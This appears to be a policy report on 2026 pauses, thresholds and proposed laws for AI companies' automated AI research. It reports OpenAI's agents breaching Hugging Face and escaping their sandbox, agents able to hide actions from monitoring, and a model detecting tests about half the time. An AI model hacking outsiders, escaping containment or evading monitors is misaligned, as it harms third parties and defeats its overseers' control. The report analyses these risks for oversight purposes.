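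OpenAI attributed the two-week pause in reinforcement learning to both the breach and Astra's abilities, and added that "rapid progress in our internal research" had made the work on safeguards more urgent. It told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The remark about internal research is the closest OpenAI came to citing automated AI research as a reason. But the company did not mention the High or Critical level for self-improvement, and its measures mainly concerned monitoring, alignment and containment.

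Anthropic's postponed pretraining run is the most plausible exception. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that the delay was meant mainly to better secure the next model's weights and improve its alignment. Amodei also wrote that no incident, or credible concern about one, had caused the delay. Security and alignment are also the main subjects of Anthropic's recommendations for a developer that reaches the AI-research threshold.

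The timing suggests that the threshold didn't formally trigger the delay. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, the prospectus of 26 October already mentioned a delay of "more than a month". Anthropic declared the threshold met 15 days later. Its managers may well have expected this and wanted better protection in place first, but Amodei's explanation of the delay doesn't mention the threshold.

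The 14-day wait that Amodei announced in November targets automated AI research, but it only limits how Anthropic uses a finished model and does not stop training.

### Why no AI-research threshold stopped any work

OpenAI's rules for the Critical level are the same for self-improvement as for cyberattacks. It halted some work because it judged that Astra might be at the Critical level for cyberattacks. It halted none over self-improvement because it has never announced that a model might be at the Critical level there. The events of 2026 therefore did not test whether OpenAI would halt work over Critical self-improvement.

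Anthropic declared its threshold met on 10 November, and no new halt is known to have followed. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 had come out the day before, and the company's shares began trading on 19 November. The lack of a known halt is consistent with Anthropic's policy, which no longer requires one, but it also suggests that reaching the threshold has little effect on the company's development unless its managers choose to act.

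A more favourable explanation is that other safeguards caught the danger first. A model that can do several days of research alone is probably also good at finding gaps in its sandbox, and an escape is far easier to recognise than faster research. In September a monitor flagged the breach within 15 minutes, whereas METR needed 11 weeks to estimate Anthropic's pace. If dangerous research ability usually comes with dangerous hacking ability, a company may have stopped work because of the hacking long before it could establish that the model's research ability was dangerous.

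This explanation fits the September escape much better than the July breach. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack four days before OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible. Axios reports that OpenAI had warning signs weeks earlier. The safeguards either missed these signs or didn't prompt a strong enough response, and OpenAI stopped work only after the harm had occurred.

The pauses also addressed only part of what makes automated AI research dangerous. Better isolation makes a model less likely to escape or be stolen, but a system could speed up research fivefold inside an isolated cluster without triggering any containment alarms. It could also bias the training of its successor while changing only files it had permission to change. Once OpenAI had repaired its network, it no longer had a containment reason to keep research slow.

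Meanwhile, the use of AI in research was growing quickly. Transformer reports that OpenAI had increased the share of its computing power devoted to writing internal AI code a hundredfold in six months. The share may have been tiny at first, so research did not necessarily become a hundred times faster. Still, a company with an AI-research threshold should examine a change like this, and none of OpenAI's known pauses was caused by one.

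Other safeguards probably stopped some models that would also have been dangerous as researchers. But those safeguards don't make up for a weak AI-research threshold, because they would not catch a well-behaved system that made progress too fast for people to follow.

### The cost in time

OpenAI's two pauses in frontier training took up 25 of the 73 days between 20 July and 1 October, or about a third. They did not cover exactly the same models, and other research continued, so the company lost much less than a third of its work. The delay had no fixed end for the researchers affected. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* quotes Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, as saying that people could not proceed until their training runs met the new requirements.

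OpenAI had to pause training twice. After the July breach, it cut many of the connections between its training systems and the internet but kept some for purposes such as logging. OpenAI's agents later found weaknesses in almost all the remaining services that gave them limited internet access, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. The August repairs were too limited to prevent the September escape. A longer first pause might have prevented the second, although OpenAI could not have known in August how long would be enough.

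Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If progress runs at twice the baseline rate, six weeks of it equals 12 weeks at the baseline rate. But Anthropic has continued its smaller research projects, which will make up for some of the delay, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). The models trained in January may therefore benefit from ideas that would have come too late for a November training run.

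An earlier decision may have set Anthropic back more. Tech Trenches quotes an October post in which Amodei wrote that the company had held back Mythos from February to June and probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". The model was already finished, though, and Anthropic could presumably still use it for its own research before releasing it.

All these delays are short compared with what some critics want. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development.

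### Computing power, staff and releases

OpenAI used what Business Standard described as a "vast amount" of computing power to have agents attack its training environments. It has since reserved what it calls substantial computing power to continue these tests. Neither account gives a figure. The only published estimate of OpenAI's overhead is roughly 20 percent for monitoring, which excludes these attacks and any chips that stood idle during the pauses. Stopping a training run didn't necessarily leave its chips idle, because OpenAI could have used some of them to serve customers.

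UA.News reports that dozens of Anthropic engineers had moved from improving capabilities to work such as security, monitoring and safeguards, and that more than 100 others were moving. The company had also fixed over 18,000 vulnerabilities in its internal systems. If the engineers stay in their new jobs, the moves could slow research more than the six-week delay, although some of the fixes will protect later models too.

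Safeguards had a modest effect on releases. OpenAI began releasing Astra 27 days after warning about its hacking ability. It skipped GPT-6.1 Astra but released GPT-6.2 Astra by the end of November, so customers waited less than three months between versions. OpenAI acknowledges that its new safety requirements slow releases but doesn't say by how much. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and two more models on 9 November, all on schedule, according to Tech Trenches.

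Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent on the morning that news of the training delay spread, but the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay. MSCI was adding the company to its stock indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy the shares.

### Did research output fall?

The available measurements show no slowdown. METR's data on Anthropic extend into October, so they cover the summer pause of higher-risk training environments, and they show models improving about twice as fast as before. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, when both companies were pausing some of their work.

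However, METR's estimate is too imprecise to show the effect of a short pause. If a company with a pace multiple of 2 stopped all progress for 25 days, its multiple for the year would fall to about 1.86 (2 × 340 ÷ 365). That drop would be too small to detect, because METR's confidence interval for Anthropic runs from 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate also cannot show how fast Anthropic would have progressed without the pause.

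Nobody can measure the effect of the postponed pretraining run yet. Anthropic has to train the model, develop it further and test it before anyone can compare its abilities with the earlier trend.

No comparable outside estimate exists for OpenAI, although its pauses are better documented. The company's statements about cost and delay are credible, since it had little reason to exaggerate them to customers and investors. But OpenAI doesn't appear to have published how many experiments it lost or how much later its models arrived, and outsiders can't calculate the loss without those figures.

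### What rests on the companies' word

Outsiders can confirm the Hugging Face breach because the victim reported it and METR investigated it. The public has only OpenAI's account of when its pauses started and ended, what they covered, and the test results that led it to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. The public also has only Anthropic's account of its pause over the summer.

In a pilot review of some of OpenAI's safeguards earlier in 2026, the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting the safeguards it was using, but the two organisations had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). It is therefore uncertain how much protection the pauses provided.

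Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for pretraining or will see the run begin. The blog still believes that the company moved something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. That inference is reasonable for the delay of more than a month, but it doesn't show that Anthropic would otherwise have been ready to start in November. Mint's *Why is Anthropic delaying its next AI model until 2027?* reports that Amodei said the delay could last beyond January if he is not satisfied with progress on safety and security, which Anthropic will judge for itself.

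## What holds the companies to their safeguards when rivals press on?

OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some work for a few weeks in 2026 and stayed at the frontier. A company that restricted its research agents for much longer might fall behind, and very little outside the company would stop it from loosening the restrictions to catch up. American state laws mostly require developers to disclose how they manage risk. Limits that would bind every company are still only proposals.

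80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026) explains that each week a company holds back, its rivals can release a better model and win over customers, investors and researchers. Even if they all agree that a slowdown would make AI safer, none wants to go first. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter saying that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

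### How a small handicap grows

Suppose two companies start level, and each needs 20 weeks to develop a generation of models. One requires human approvals that make every generation take 10 percent longer. If development never speeds up, the careful company finishes its fifth generation after 110 weeks. Its rival finished its fifth 10 weeks earlier and is halfway through its sixth.

Now suppose that each new model speeds up research enough to cut the time needed for the next one by a fifth. The careful company finishes its fifth generation after about 74 weeks, less than seven weeks after the rival finished its own fifth. That is a smaller gap in weeks than before, but the rival has by then just finished its sixth generation, so the gap in generations has doubled.

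The example assumes that the faster company never has an accident. OpenAI lost 25 days of frontier training to its two pauses, almost as much time as the careful company loses over two of its original 20-week generations. Safeguards that prevent such incidents may therefore save much of the time they take. But a company's own losses are a poor guide to how careful it should be, because most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people.

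80,000 Hours also reports that the people who tested Astra for OpenAI found that it could tell about half the time that it was being tested. They told OpenAI that they couldn't determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. One would expect this from a company under competitive pressure, although OpenAI may have thought its other safeguards were sufficient.

### OpenAI's competitor clause

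OpenAI's April 2025 framework allows the company to lower its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that the risk has changed. It must also publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. 80,000 Hours omits these conditions, paraphrasing the clause as permission to cut corners when somebody else does.

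The reasoning behind the clause makes most sense for misuse. If anyone can already get help with a pathogen from a rival's model, OpenAI's filters prevent less harm than they used to. But a rival's automated AI researcher doesn't make OpenAI's less dangerous. If each of the two companies had an independent 2 percent chance of losing control of its system in a given year, the chance of at least one doing so would be almost 4 percent (1 − 0.98²).

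OpenAI would also struggle to meet the clause's first condition, because a rival would run its automated researcher on its own premises, where OpenAI can't inspect the safeguards. OpenAI doesn't appear to have used the clause. It also doesn't need the clause to go faster, because it decides for itself which safeguards are adequate and has been rewriting the framework since August.

### Why Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause

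Anthropic's old promise to pause also had an exception for rivals, in a footnote. Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund trace its history for GovAI. In 2023 the exception covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent. The second version of the policy extended it to any developer that had passed or was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. In that case, Anthropic said it would also press the US government to regulate.

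In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the promise. Anthropic explained that its policy had strengthened its own safeguards and encouraged other companies to adopt similar frameworks, but had disappointed it in three ways:

- **Unclear thresholds.** Anthropic's models passed most of its quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial, and by the time such studies finished, stronger models were available. Evidence this ambiguous did little to persuade other companies or governments to act.
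- **Politics.** Governments had moved slowly on AI safety and were giving priority to competitiveness and economic growth.
- **Cost.** One company might find the strictest safeguards impossible. Anthropic cited RAND's judgement that SL5 security, the highest level on its scale, is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

Anthropic could have kept the promise by defining its higher standards so loosely that they were easy to meet. It rejected that option as contrary to the spirit of the policy.

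Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defended it in a blog post that Williams and Freund discuss. He said the biggest change in the new version was the move away from an implied promise to pause unilaterally. He stressed how much work even the existing ASL-3 security had taken, and wrote that sufficient regulation did not look likely.

Anthropic gave the further reason that a company has a motive not to admit a threshold has been met if doing so triggers expensive safeguards or a halt. The events of November give this argument some support. Anthropic declared its AI-research threshold met nine days before its shares began trading, when the declaration required no halt. Had it required one, the company's managers would have had a strong reason to call the evidence inconclusive. But a declaration with few consequences for the company does little to restrain it.

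### The dispute over the withdrawal

Williams and Freund were rather negative about the change at first but became more positive as they studied it. Their main worry is that Anthropic is now more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. A company that had promised to pause and then didn't would face public scrutiny and perhaps regulators. If it did pause, that would credibly signal to rivals and governments that the danger was serious. A report in which a company admits to a high risk and then justifies going ahead is unlikely to have the same effect.

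Williams and Freund still preferred withdrawing the promise to keeping it. With the promise in place, Anthropic could have honored it and fallen behind, or used the exception, which would have tempted it to argue that its own models added little to the danger. They thought it better to be open about the constraint, partly because they had never thought a pause likely. They also welcomed Anthropic's new commitment to try hard to match any rival's more effective safeguard if it can do so at a similar cost.

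However, they thought Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals or board approval before it deploys models above a certain capability level. Neither would have slowed it much. They also argued that if collective action is the real problem, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation. Its chief executive has since done so, in June and again in the autumn.

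Other critics doubt that Anthropic means to accept a limit. Nathan Calvin's list of complaints about the company, which Mowshowitz discusses, included the rewritten policy and a draft bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress. Calvin objected that the bill would override significant parts of state law and make it very hard for the federal government to block a company's development or deployment of AI. Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled some of the items better, including the bill, but defended the rewritten policy as necessary for flexibility. He also pointed to costly choices that Anthropic had made for safety, such as strict biological filters that put off some scientific customers.

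Much of this dispute is about whether Anthropic has to stay at the frontier to make other companies safer. Amodei calls his strategy a "race to the top". When a job candidate chooses Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, Amodei asks the candidate to tell the companies they turned down, which he says then take more interest in the practice. He believes this works best for the leading company but concedes it still works to some extent for others. Mowshowitz uses that concession in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* to argue that if a company in second place can do most of the good, Anthropic loses less by pausing than its argument for withdrawing the promise implies. Neither side can settle this with evidence, because nobody has measured how much influence a company loses when it falls behind.

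### Amodei's proposals for common limits

In June 2026 Anthropic suggested a "global coordination mechanism" to slow or pause AI development, loosely modeled on nuclear arms control. All the leading developers would have to take part and show credibly that they had slowed down. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that he didn't think it was a genuine call to slow down. In their July letter, the employees asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter.

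In September, Amodei went further and called for outside evaluators inside every frontier company, common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress among companies in democratic countries, and then an attempt to reach agreement with authoritarian governments. He wrote that an extra year or two before models reached critical levels could greatly reduce the danger if companies used the time to work on alignment. An agreement among rivals to hold back their products could violate competition law, so Amodei suggested limited antitrust exemptions for cooperation on safety, according to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI*.

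His November essay outlines a law for frontier companies. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* summarises its five parts:

- Companies would assess risks whenever they began to train a frontier model or use it internally, as well as before release.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models, and regulators could block a release, a training run or an internal use that posed an unacceptable risk.
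- Every frontier company would admit embedded evaluators.
- A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to advance later frontier models, except for safety work.
- An agency would set capability thresholds beyond which a company could not train or deploy a model without matching improvements in safety.

Amodei still rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build advanced AI first. He also wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. That position, if Anthropic holds to it, addresses part of Calvin's complaint about the draft bill.

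### How much would a waiting period slow research?

The waiting period would limit a research agent more directly than anything else in Amodei's plan. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* he compares it to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor.

During the wait, the company continues its research with the previous model. Suppose the new model would make research *s* times as fast. In a wait of *w* days, the company does work that the new model would have finished in *w*/*s* days, so it loses *w*(1 − 1/*s*) days. If the new model makes research 25 percent faster, Anthropic loses 2.8 days in its own 14-day wait and would lose 12 to 18 days in a wait of 60 to 90 days. If the new model doubles the speed, the losses are 7 days and 30 to 45 days.

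Häggström, who thinks that AI development should stop, finds Anthropic's 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that full self-improvement would need six more generations of Claude to reach a critical level of capability. Six 14-day waits would add only 84 days, and the actual delay would be shorter because the older models would keep working.

A longer wait would have more effect as development sped up. If a company finished a new model every four weeks and had to wait 60 days before using each one for research, its researchers would always be working with a model at least two generations behind the latest. This would weaken the loop in which each model speeds up work on the next.

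The exemption for safety work could undo much of that effect. Research on making models follow instructions more reliably is safety work, but it may also make them better researchers. If the company decides which projects count as safety work, it can use its newest model from the first day.

### OpenAI's proposal for capability limits

In OpenAI's statement of 30 November, Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, propose an industry-wide limit on how far AI may surpass people. The limit could rise as safeguards and human abilities improve. According to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), they wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future, and asked other leading developers to make the same commitment. They argue that common standards would let a company be careful without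 falling behind rivals, and say OpenAI's own pause in September hurt it competitively.

OpenAI suggests measuring capability partly by perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts text. If the model gives probability *p*ᵢ to the *i*-th piece of text before seeing it, its perplexity over *N* pieces is exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ). A model that gave the correct piece a one-in-ten chance every time would have a perplexity of 10.

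These scores are hard to compare between companies. Suppose one model treats a word as a single piece and gives it a 1 percent chance, while another splits the word into two pieces and gives each a 10 percent chance. Both models give the whole word the same probability (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01), yet the first scores 100 and the second scores 10. Companies would have to agree on the test text and correct for differences in how their models split it.

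InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledges this difficulty, and also that perplexity misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. The second problem matters more for automated AI research, because a company could greatly speed up its research without improving perplexity if it trained an existing model to reason for longer, gave it better tools and ran thousands of copies. OpenAI proposes using other evaluations alongside perplexity, and a limit on research agents would depend on them. OpenAI has published its own models' scores, but outsiders can't verify them.

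For the first threshold, OpenAI proposes that developers show they can monitor their models reliably. This suits research agents better, because monitoring is one of the main safeguards on their work. But the proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits and what role governments would play, so a rival could ignore it without penalty.

In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues suggest a different way for companies to slow down together. If automated research passed a danger threshold, the government would encourage companies to move resources from the riskiest research to work that made automation safer or spread the benefits of existing AI. One of their criteria for any intervention is that it must not systematically disadvantage more cautious companies. The proposal might meet less resistance than a halt, since companies could keep their staff and chips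 busy. The paper recommends only preparation for now, because its authors are not sure that the benefits of slowing down would exceed the harms.

### Google's faster progress with Gemini

While its two main rivals were calling for limits, Google was talking about its success in catching up. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who became head of Google DeepMind in August, told the Financial Times at the end of November that advances in recursive self-improvement had sped up development and led to Gemini's recent performance gains, according to Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026). Mathur (2026), in *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*, quotes him as saying that "being at the frontier is priority zero".

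Kavukcuoglu gave no figure for the effect. He said that Google would keep people overseeing the process, for fear of losing control. The unwire.hk article *AI 自我改進帶動 Gemini 能力躍升 Google DeepMind 主管稱仍須保留人類監督* (2026) cautions that the interview does not show that Gemini can develop its own successor. An executive has an interest in telling investors that his models improve themselves, so his remarks are weak evidence of how much faster Google is moving.

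They do bear on the acceleration level in Google's own framework, which requires that Google's use of a model has substantially sped up AI progress. Kavukcuoglu's account describes such use and comes close to describing a substantial speed-up. If Google thinks the speed-up is not "substantial", it could publish the estimate behind that judgement.

The interview also shows why Anthropic or OpenAI would hesitate to restrict its own agents for long. A rival now credits self-improvement with restoring its position and, as far as published accounts of the interview show, has not offered to slow down.

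### What outsiders can enforce

| Measure | How far it reaches AI research inside a company | Could it limit a research agent? |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | They can examine training, internal use and safety practices | No, they can only report |
| White House accord | Through companies' own internal controls and auditors | Only if a company chooses |
| California's SB 53 | Covers catastrophic risk from internal use | Mainly disclosure, but the state can penalise a company that breaks its own published framework |
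| New York's RAISE Act | Through published frameworks and incident reports | Mainly disclosure |
| Illinois audit law | Through outside checks on a company's safety practices | Mainly disclosure |
| EU code of practice | Covers development, but its reach over models used only internally is uncertain | Possibly, for a model that the company also sells in Europe |
| Amodei's proposed law | Covers training and internal use | Yes, if enacted |

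Embedded evaluators have the most access. Amodei's plan would let them into a company's offices, systems and internal risk assessments, and allow them to publish their findings with limited exceptions for confidentiality and security. Anthropic committed to this in September, and OpenAI followed. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic agreed in October to an independent assessment by METR. But Mowshowitz writes that the companies have not given evaluators the full access an employee has, partly to protect their intellectual property.

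Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. But bank supervisors have the legal authority to order a bank to change what it does. An evaluator who discovers that a company has removed human approval from its training runs can only tell the company and, if the agreement permits, the public.

Six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, the Associated Press reported that month in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. A board committee could restrict a research agent with or without the accord.

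California's SB 53 legally requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework that covers, among other things, catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, and to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of that risk. The state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which is about what a company with a $1 billion annual budget for research staff spends on them in nine hours. A company's failure to follow its own framework counts as a violation.

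SB 53 enforces whatever limits a company writes into its framework. A company that promised to have people approve every change to a successor model's training could face a penalty for breaking that promise. But for legal purposes Anthropic relies on a separate compliance framework, which according to Calvin has no binding provisions on internal deployment. Mowshowitz worries that companies will keep writing one document for the law and another for the policies they actually follow. The act also defines catastrophic risk by outcomes such as mass deaths or enormous damage, so doubling the pace of research would not by itself qualify.

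New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, likewise relies on published frameworks and incident reports. The Illinois law adds audits. An auditor could find that a company's agents had more freedom than its framework allowed, which the company might not report itself. In both states, outsiders can hold a company to a limit on its research agents only if a rule or promise already sets that limit.

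The EU's code of practice comes closest to setting a limit. Companies that sign it agree to develop or use a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. The code spells out duties under the EU's AI Act, which lets the European Commission fine developers and restrict a model's sale. But the company makes the first judgement of what is acceptable, and the act mainly concerns models on the European market. A developer that used a model only for its own research in California could argue that the act did not apply.

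None of these measures clearly gives an outsider the power to stop a company from using an automated AI researcher internally. Amodei's proposed law would, since regulators could block internal use. They would first need to know what the company was doing, and some limits are much easier to check than others. An evaluator with access to a company's computing records could see which model was used for each research job and when, and so confirm that the company had observed a waiting period. But the records would not show whether the person who approved a new training method had understood it.

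## Could AI scientists deliver the promised benefits with less autonomy?

An AI company might not need an automated AI researcher to produce new medicines or mathematics, though nobody outside the company can yet stop it from running one. The company could keep people in charge of the research, build systems that predict but don't act, or use AI only in fields where a computer can check the results. If it does run automated researchers, it could use them on safety first.

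### People in charge, AI as assistant

The case for keeping people in charge is that agents can do most of the work while people make the important decisions. OpenAI says its research works this way now, and that the company should not pursue fully autonomous self-improvement until it can do so safely.

Agents already do a lot of work under this arrangement. Kahn reports that in mid-August 2026 OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 days of agent work for every day of human work. Each researcher was running more experiments than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025. Some teams had stopped holding office hours because agents solved the problems that colleagues used to bring. But the 3.1 figure measures effort, and a day of an agent's work may be worth much less than a day of a person's.

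Researchers could probably get more help of this kind. The median researcher at OpenAI spent over $600 a day on computing for agents, while one at the 90th percentile spent over $7,000. Some of that gap must come from differences in the work, but some people are better at managing many agents, and others could learn from them.

People can also improve the results. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes a system that investigates a question by itself and then lets a scientist choose which hypotheses to pursue next. With a scientist steering, the system built a model that predicts the effects of genetic variants. The model beat all but one of 106 reference models and every comparable AI co-scientist. The agents did the broad experimental work, guided by the scientists' judgement. This is one result on one task, and all the work was computational. The paper also warns that steering is meaningful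 only if the scientist can understand the evidence so far.

METR found that AI had sped up Anthropic's research mainly as an assistant. Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, while people still directed the work. This suggests that AI could deliver the promised benefits with less autonomy, but it also means that a company can cross an AI-research threshold with people still in charge.

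Human direction therefore protects better against an AI system's bad decisions than against progress that outruns safety work. Faster research is welcome in medicine, but in AI it is also part of the danger.

### Bengio's Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, wants to build systems that have no goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design called Scientist AI. Unlike the AI scientists that companies promise, it would only explain and predict.

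The proposal starts from the view that an agent needs intelligence, the ability to act, and goals to be dangerous. Almost any goal gives an agent a reason to avoid being switched off and to acquire resources, since both help it succeed. Bengio would keep the intelligence, severely limit the ability to act, and train the system without giving it goals.

The design has two parts. A world model generates theories that could explain the data, giving more weight to those that are simple and fit well. An inference machine then answers questions by averaging over the theories. Suppose two theories fit the evidence equally well. One implies a 40 percent chance that a drug will damage a patient's liver, and the other implies no risk. The system should answer 20 percent. An ordinary neural network might settle on the second theory and confidently report that the drug is safe.

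Such a system could still suggest which experiments would best distinguish between the theories. The information gained from an experiment is *H*(*Y*) − *H*(*Y*|*T*), where *H*(*Y*) is the uncertainty about the result and *H*(*Y*|*T*) is the uncertainty that would remain if the correct theory were known. If two equally likely theories predict the same result, the experiment provides no information about which is right. If a positive result has a 90 percent chance under one theory and a 10 percent chance under the other, the experiment yields about 0.53 bits, out of a possible 1. People would run the experiment and add the result to the data, and the system would update its theories and suggest another experiment.

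### What has happened to the proposal since

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) presents the main result so far, a mathematical argument that the predictor at the centre of the design would be safe. The argument relies on two rules for training the predictor.

One rule is that only things like direct measurements, computer outputs and proven theorems count as facts in the training data. If a company has written that its drug is safe, the data records that the company made this claim, and the predictor has to estimate whether it is true. This is meant to stop the system from learning to imitate people, who sometimes lie and usually have goals.

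The other rule is that training must never reward a prediction for its effects on the world. A forecaster rewarded for accuracy might predict a bank run, frighten the bank's customers and so make the prediction come true. The predictor learns only from a fixed set of data, so influencing events would not increase its reward.

A separate check screens answers for harm. *The Case for Scientist AI*, from LawZero, the research organisation Bengio founded, gives the example of a user who asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55 percent chance that they would. It then estimates a 30 percent chance that releasing this answer would lead to harm, so the system withholds it.

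The safety theorem sets an upper limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

*P*(dangerous) ≤ *C* × *R*

*R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group when randomly initialised predictors are grouped by similar error scores. *C* is the most by which training can multiply that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

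The argument depends on those two numbers, which Bengio and colleagues acknowledge nobody can compute directly in practice. They expect *R* to be tiny because a catastrophe would require many coordinated errors. In their example, a predictor checks a mental-health chatbot's replies, and a catastrophe would require it to wrongly approve 100 harmful replies to each of 100 users. If each error had an independent 1 percent chance, the chance of all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000.

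The theorem doesn't assume that errors are independent, and real errors are often connected. If a predictor wrongly treats a certain kind of flattery as harmless, that one mistake might cause all 10,000 errors. The share of dangerous predictors could then be closer to 1 percent than to 10^−20,000.

The paper also lacks a finished method for sorting ordinary text into claims and facts, and LawZero says the assumptions would benefit from empirical stress-testing. The proof makes the idea more precise but doesn't show that a Scientist AI would be good at science.

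Some of the danger would remain even if Scientist AI worked. A user could repeatedly ask it what an agent would do next, carry out the answer and report what happened, which would turn the predictor into an agent. The theorem doesn't cover that use. Bengio also lists safer AI research among the purposes of the design, and a system with no goals could still help a company double its pace of research. The design would do much more to prevent a model from corrupting its successor than to keep progress slow.

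### Would systems that act win anyway?

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern argues, partly on economic grounds, that systems that only advise will lose to systems that act. If a person accounts for half the delay in a trading system's decisions, the system can never become more than twice as fast with that person involved. The better the AI becomes, the more its owner gains by removing the person.

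Gwern's best example is chess in which people play with the help of computers. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later, people mostly chose among moves that several programs suggested. Around 2007, human mistakes, even misclicks, began to decide more and more games. Since then, people's role has shrunk mostly to preparing openings.

His other argument is that acting makes a system more intelligent. A system that can choose which data to study, how long to think and which experiment to run will learn more than one that takes whatever it is given. An agent can also choose to only answer questions, so in principle it should never do worse than an adviser.

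That last point is about ability rather than safety, and a hospital might reasonably prefer a slightly weaker system that can't order drugs. Many of the useful actions on Gwern's list also require far less than full autonomy. A system that picks its own training examples, or recommends ending a trial early because the answer is already clear, doesn't need internet access or the power to train its successor. Bengio's design would get some of the same advantage by choosing informative experiments for people to run.

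Another reply is that language models acquired much of their ability by predicting fixed collections of text, so even in an agent, most of the thinking may come from a large predictor. This reply was stronger a few years ago, before companies came to depend heavily on reinforcement learning, or learning by acting, to improve models after their initial training.

Gwern's economic argument is harder to answer, especially in AI research, where experiments can be quick and rivals are close. *Tools want to become agents* argues that the best plan for reaching a goal makes good use of every available resource, including the AI itself. So if a company asked a Scientist AI how to finish its research sooner, the honest answer might be to let the system run the experiments.

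Bengio no longer rules out agents. In an interview recorded in April 2026 with the podcast host Rob Wiblin, he said the same honest predictor could become a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. That would answer much of Gwern's objection, but the proof in the July version of the safety paper doesn't cover agents built on the predictor. In his introduction, Wiblin also mentions critics who think frontier AI is advancing so fast, and costs so much to match, that Scientist AI may arrive too late to matter.

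### Fields where a computer can check the answer

If a computer can check every result, people don't have to trust the system that produced it. In mathematics, a program called a proof assistant can test each step of a formal proof against fixed rules. A company could run thousands of copies of a model for a month in a sealed cluster, with almost no access to the outside world, and the proof assistant would still reject a false proof.

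Bengio and colleagues also see a place for narrow systems, including ones that take actions. They suggest training small models on the output of a more general one, so that each has some of the general model's skill but knowledge of only its own field. A narrow system's actions could also be limited, for instance to operating a drug-discovery robot.

Fields vary a great deal in how much a computer can check.

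| Field | What a computer can check | What it can't check |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Whether a formal proof follows the rules | Whether the theorem is important, or says what people meant |
| Algorithms and chip design | Speed, size and performance on tests | Faults that the tests don't cover |
| Protein structures | Agreement with shapes already measured in a laboratory | The shape of a new protein, without an experiment |
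| Medicine | Some predicted properties of a drug | Whether patients get better |
| AI research | Training cost and benchmark scores | Whether a new model has hidden aims |

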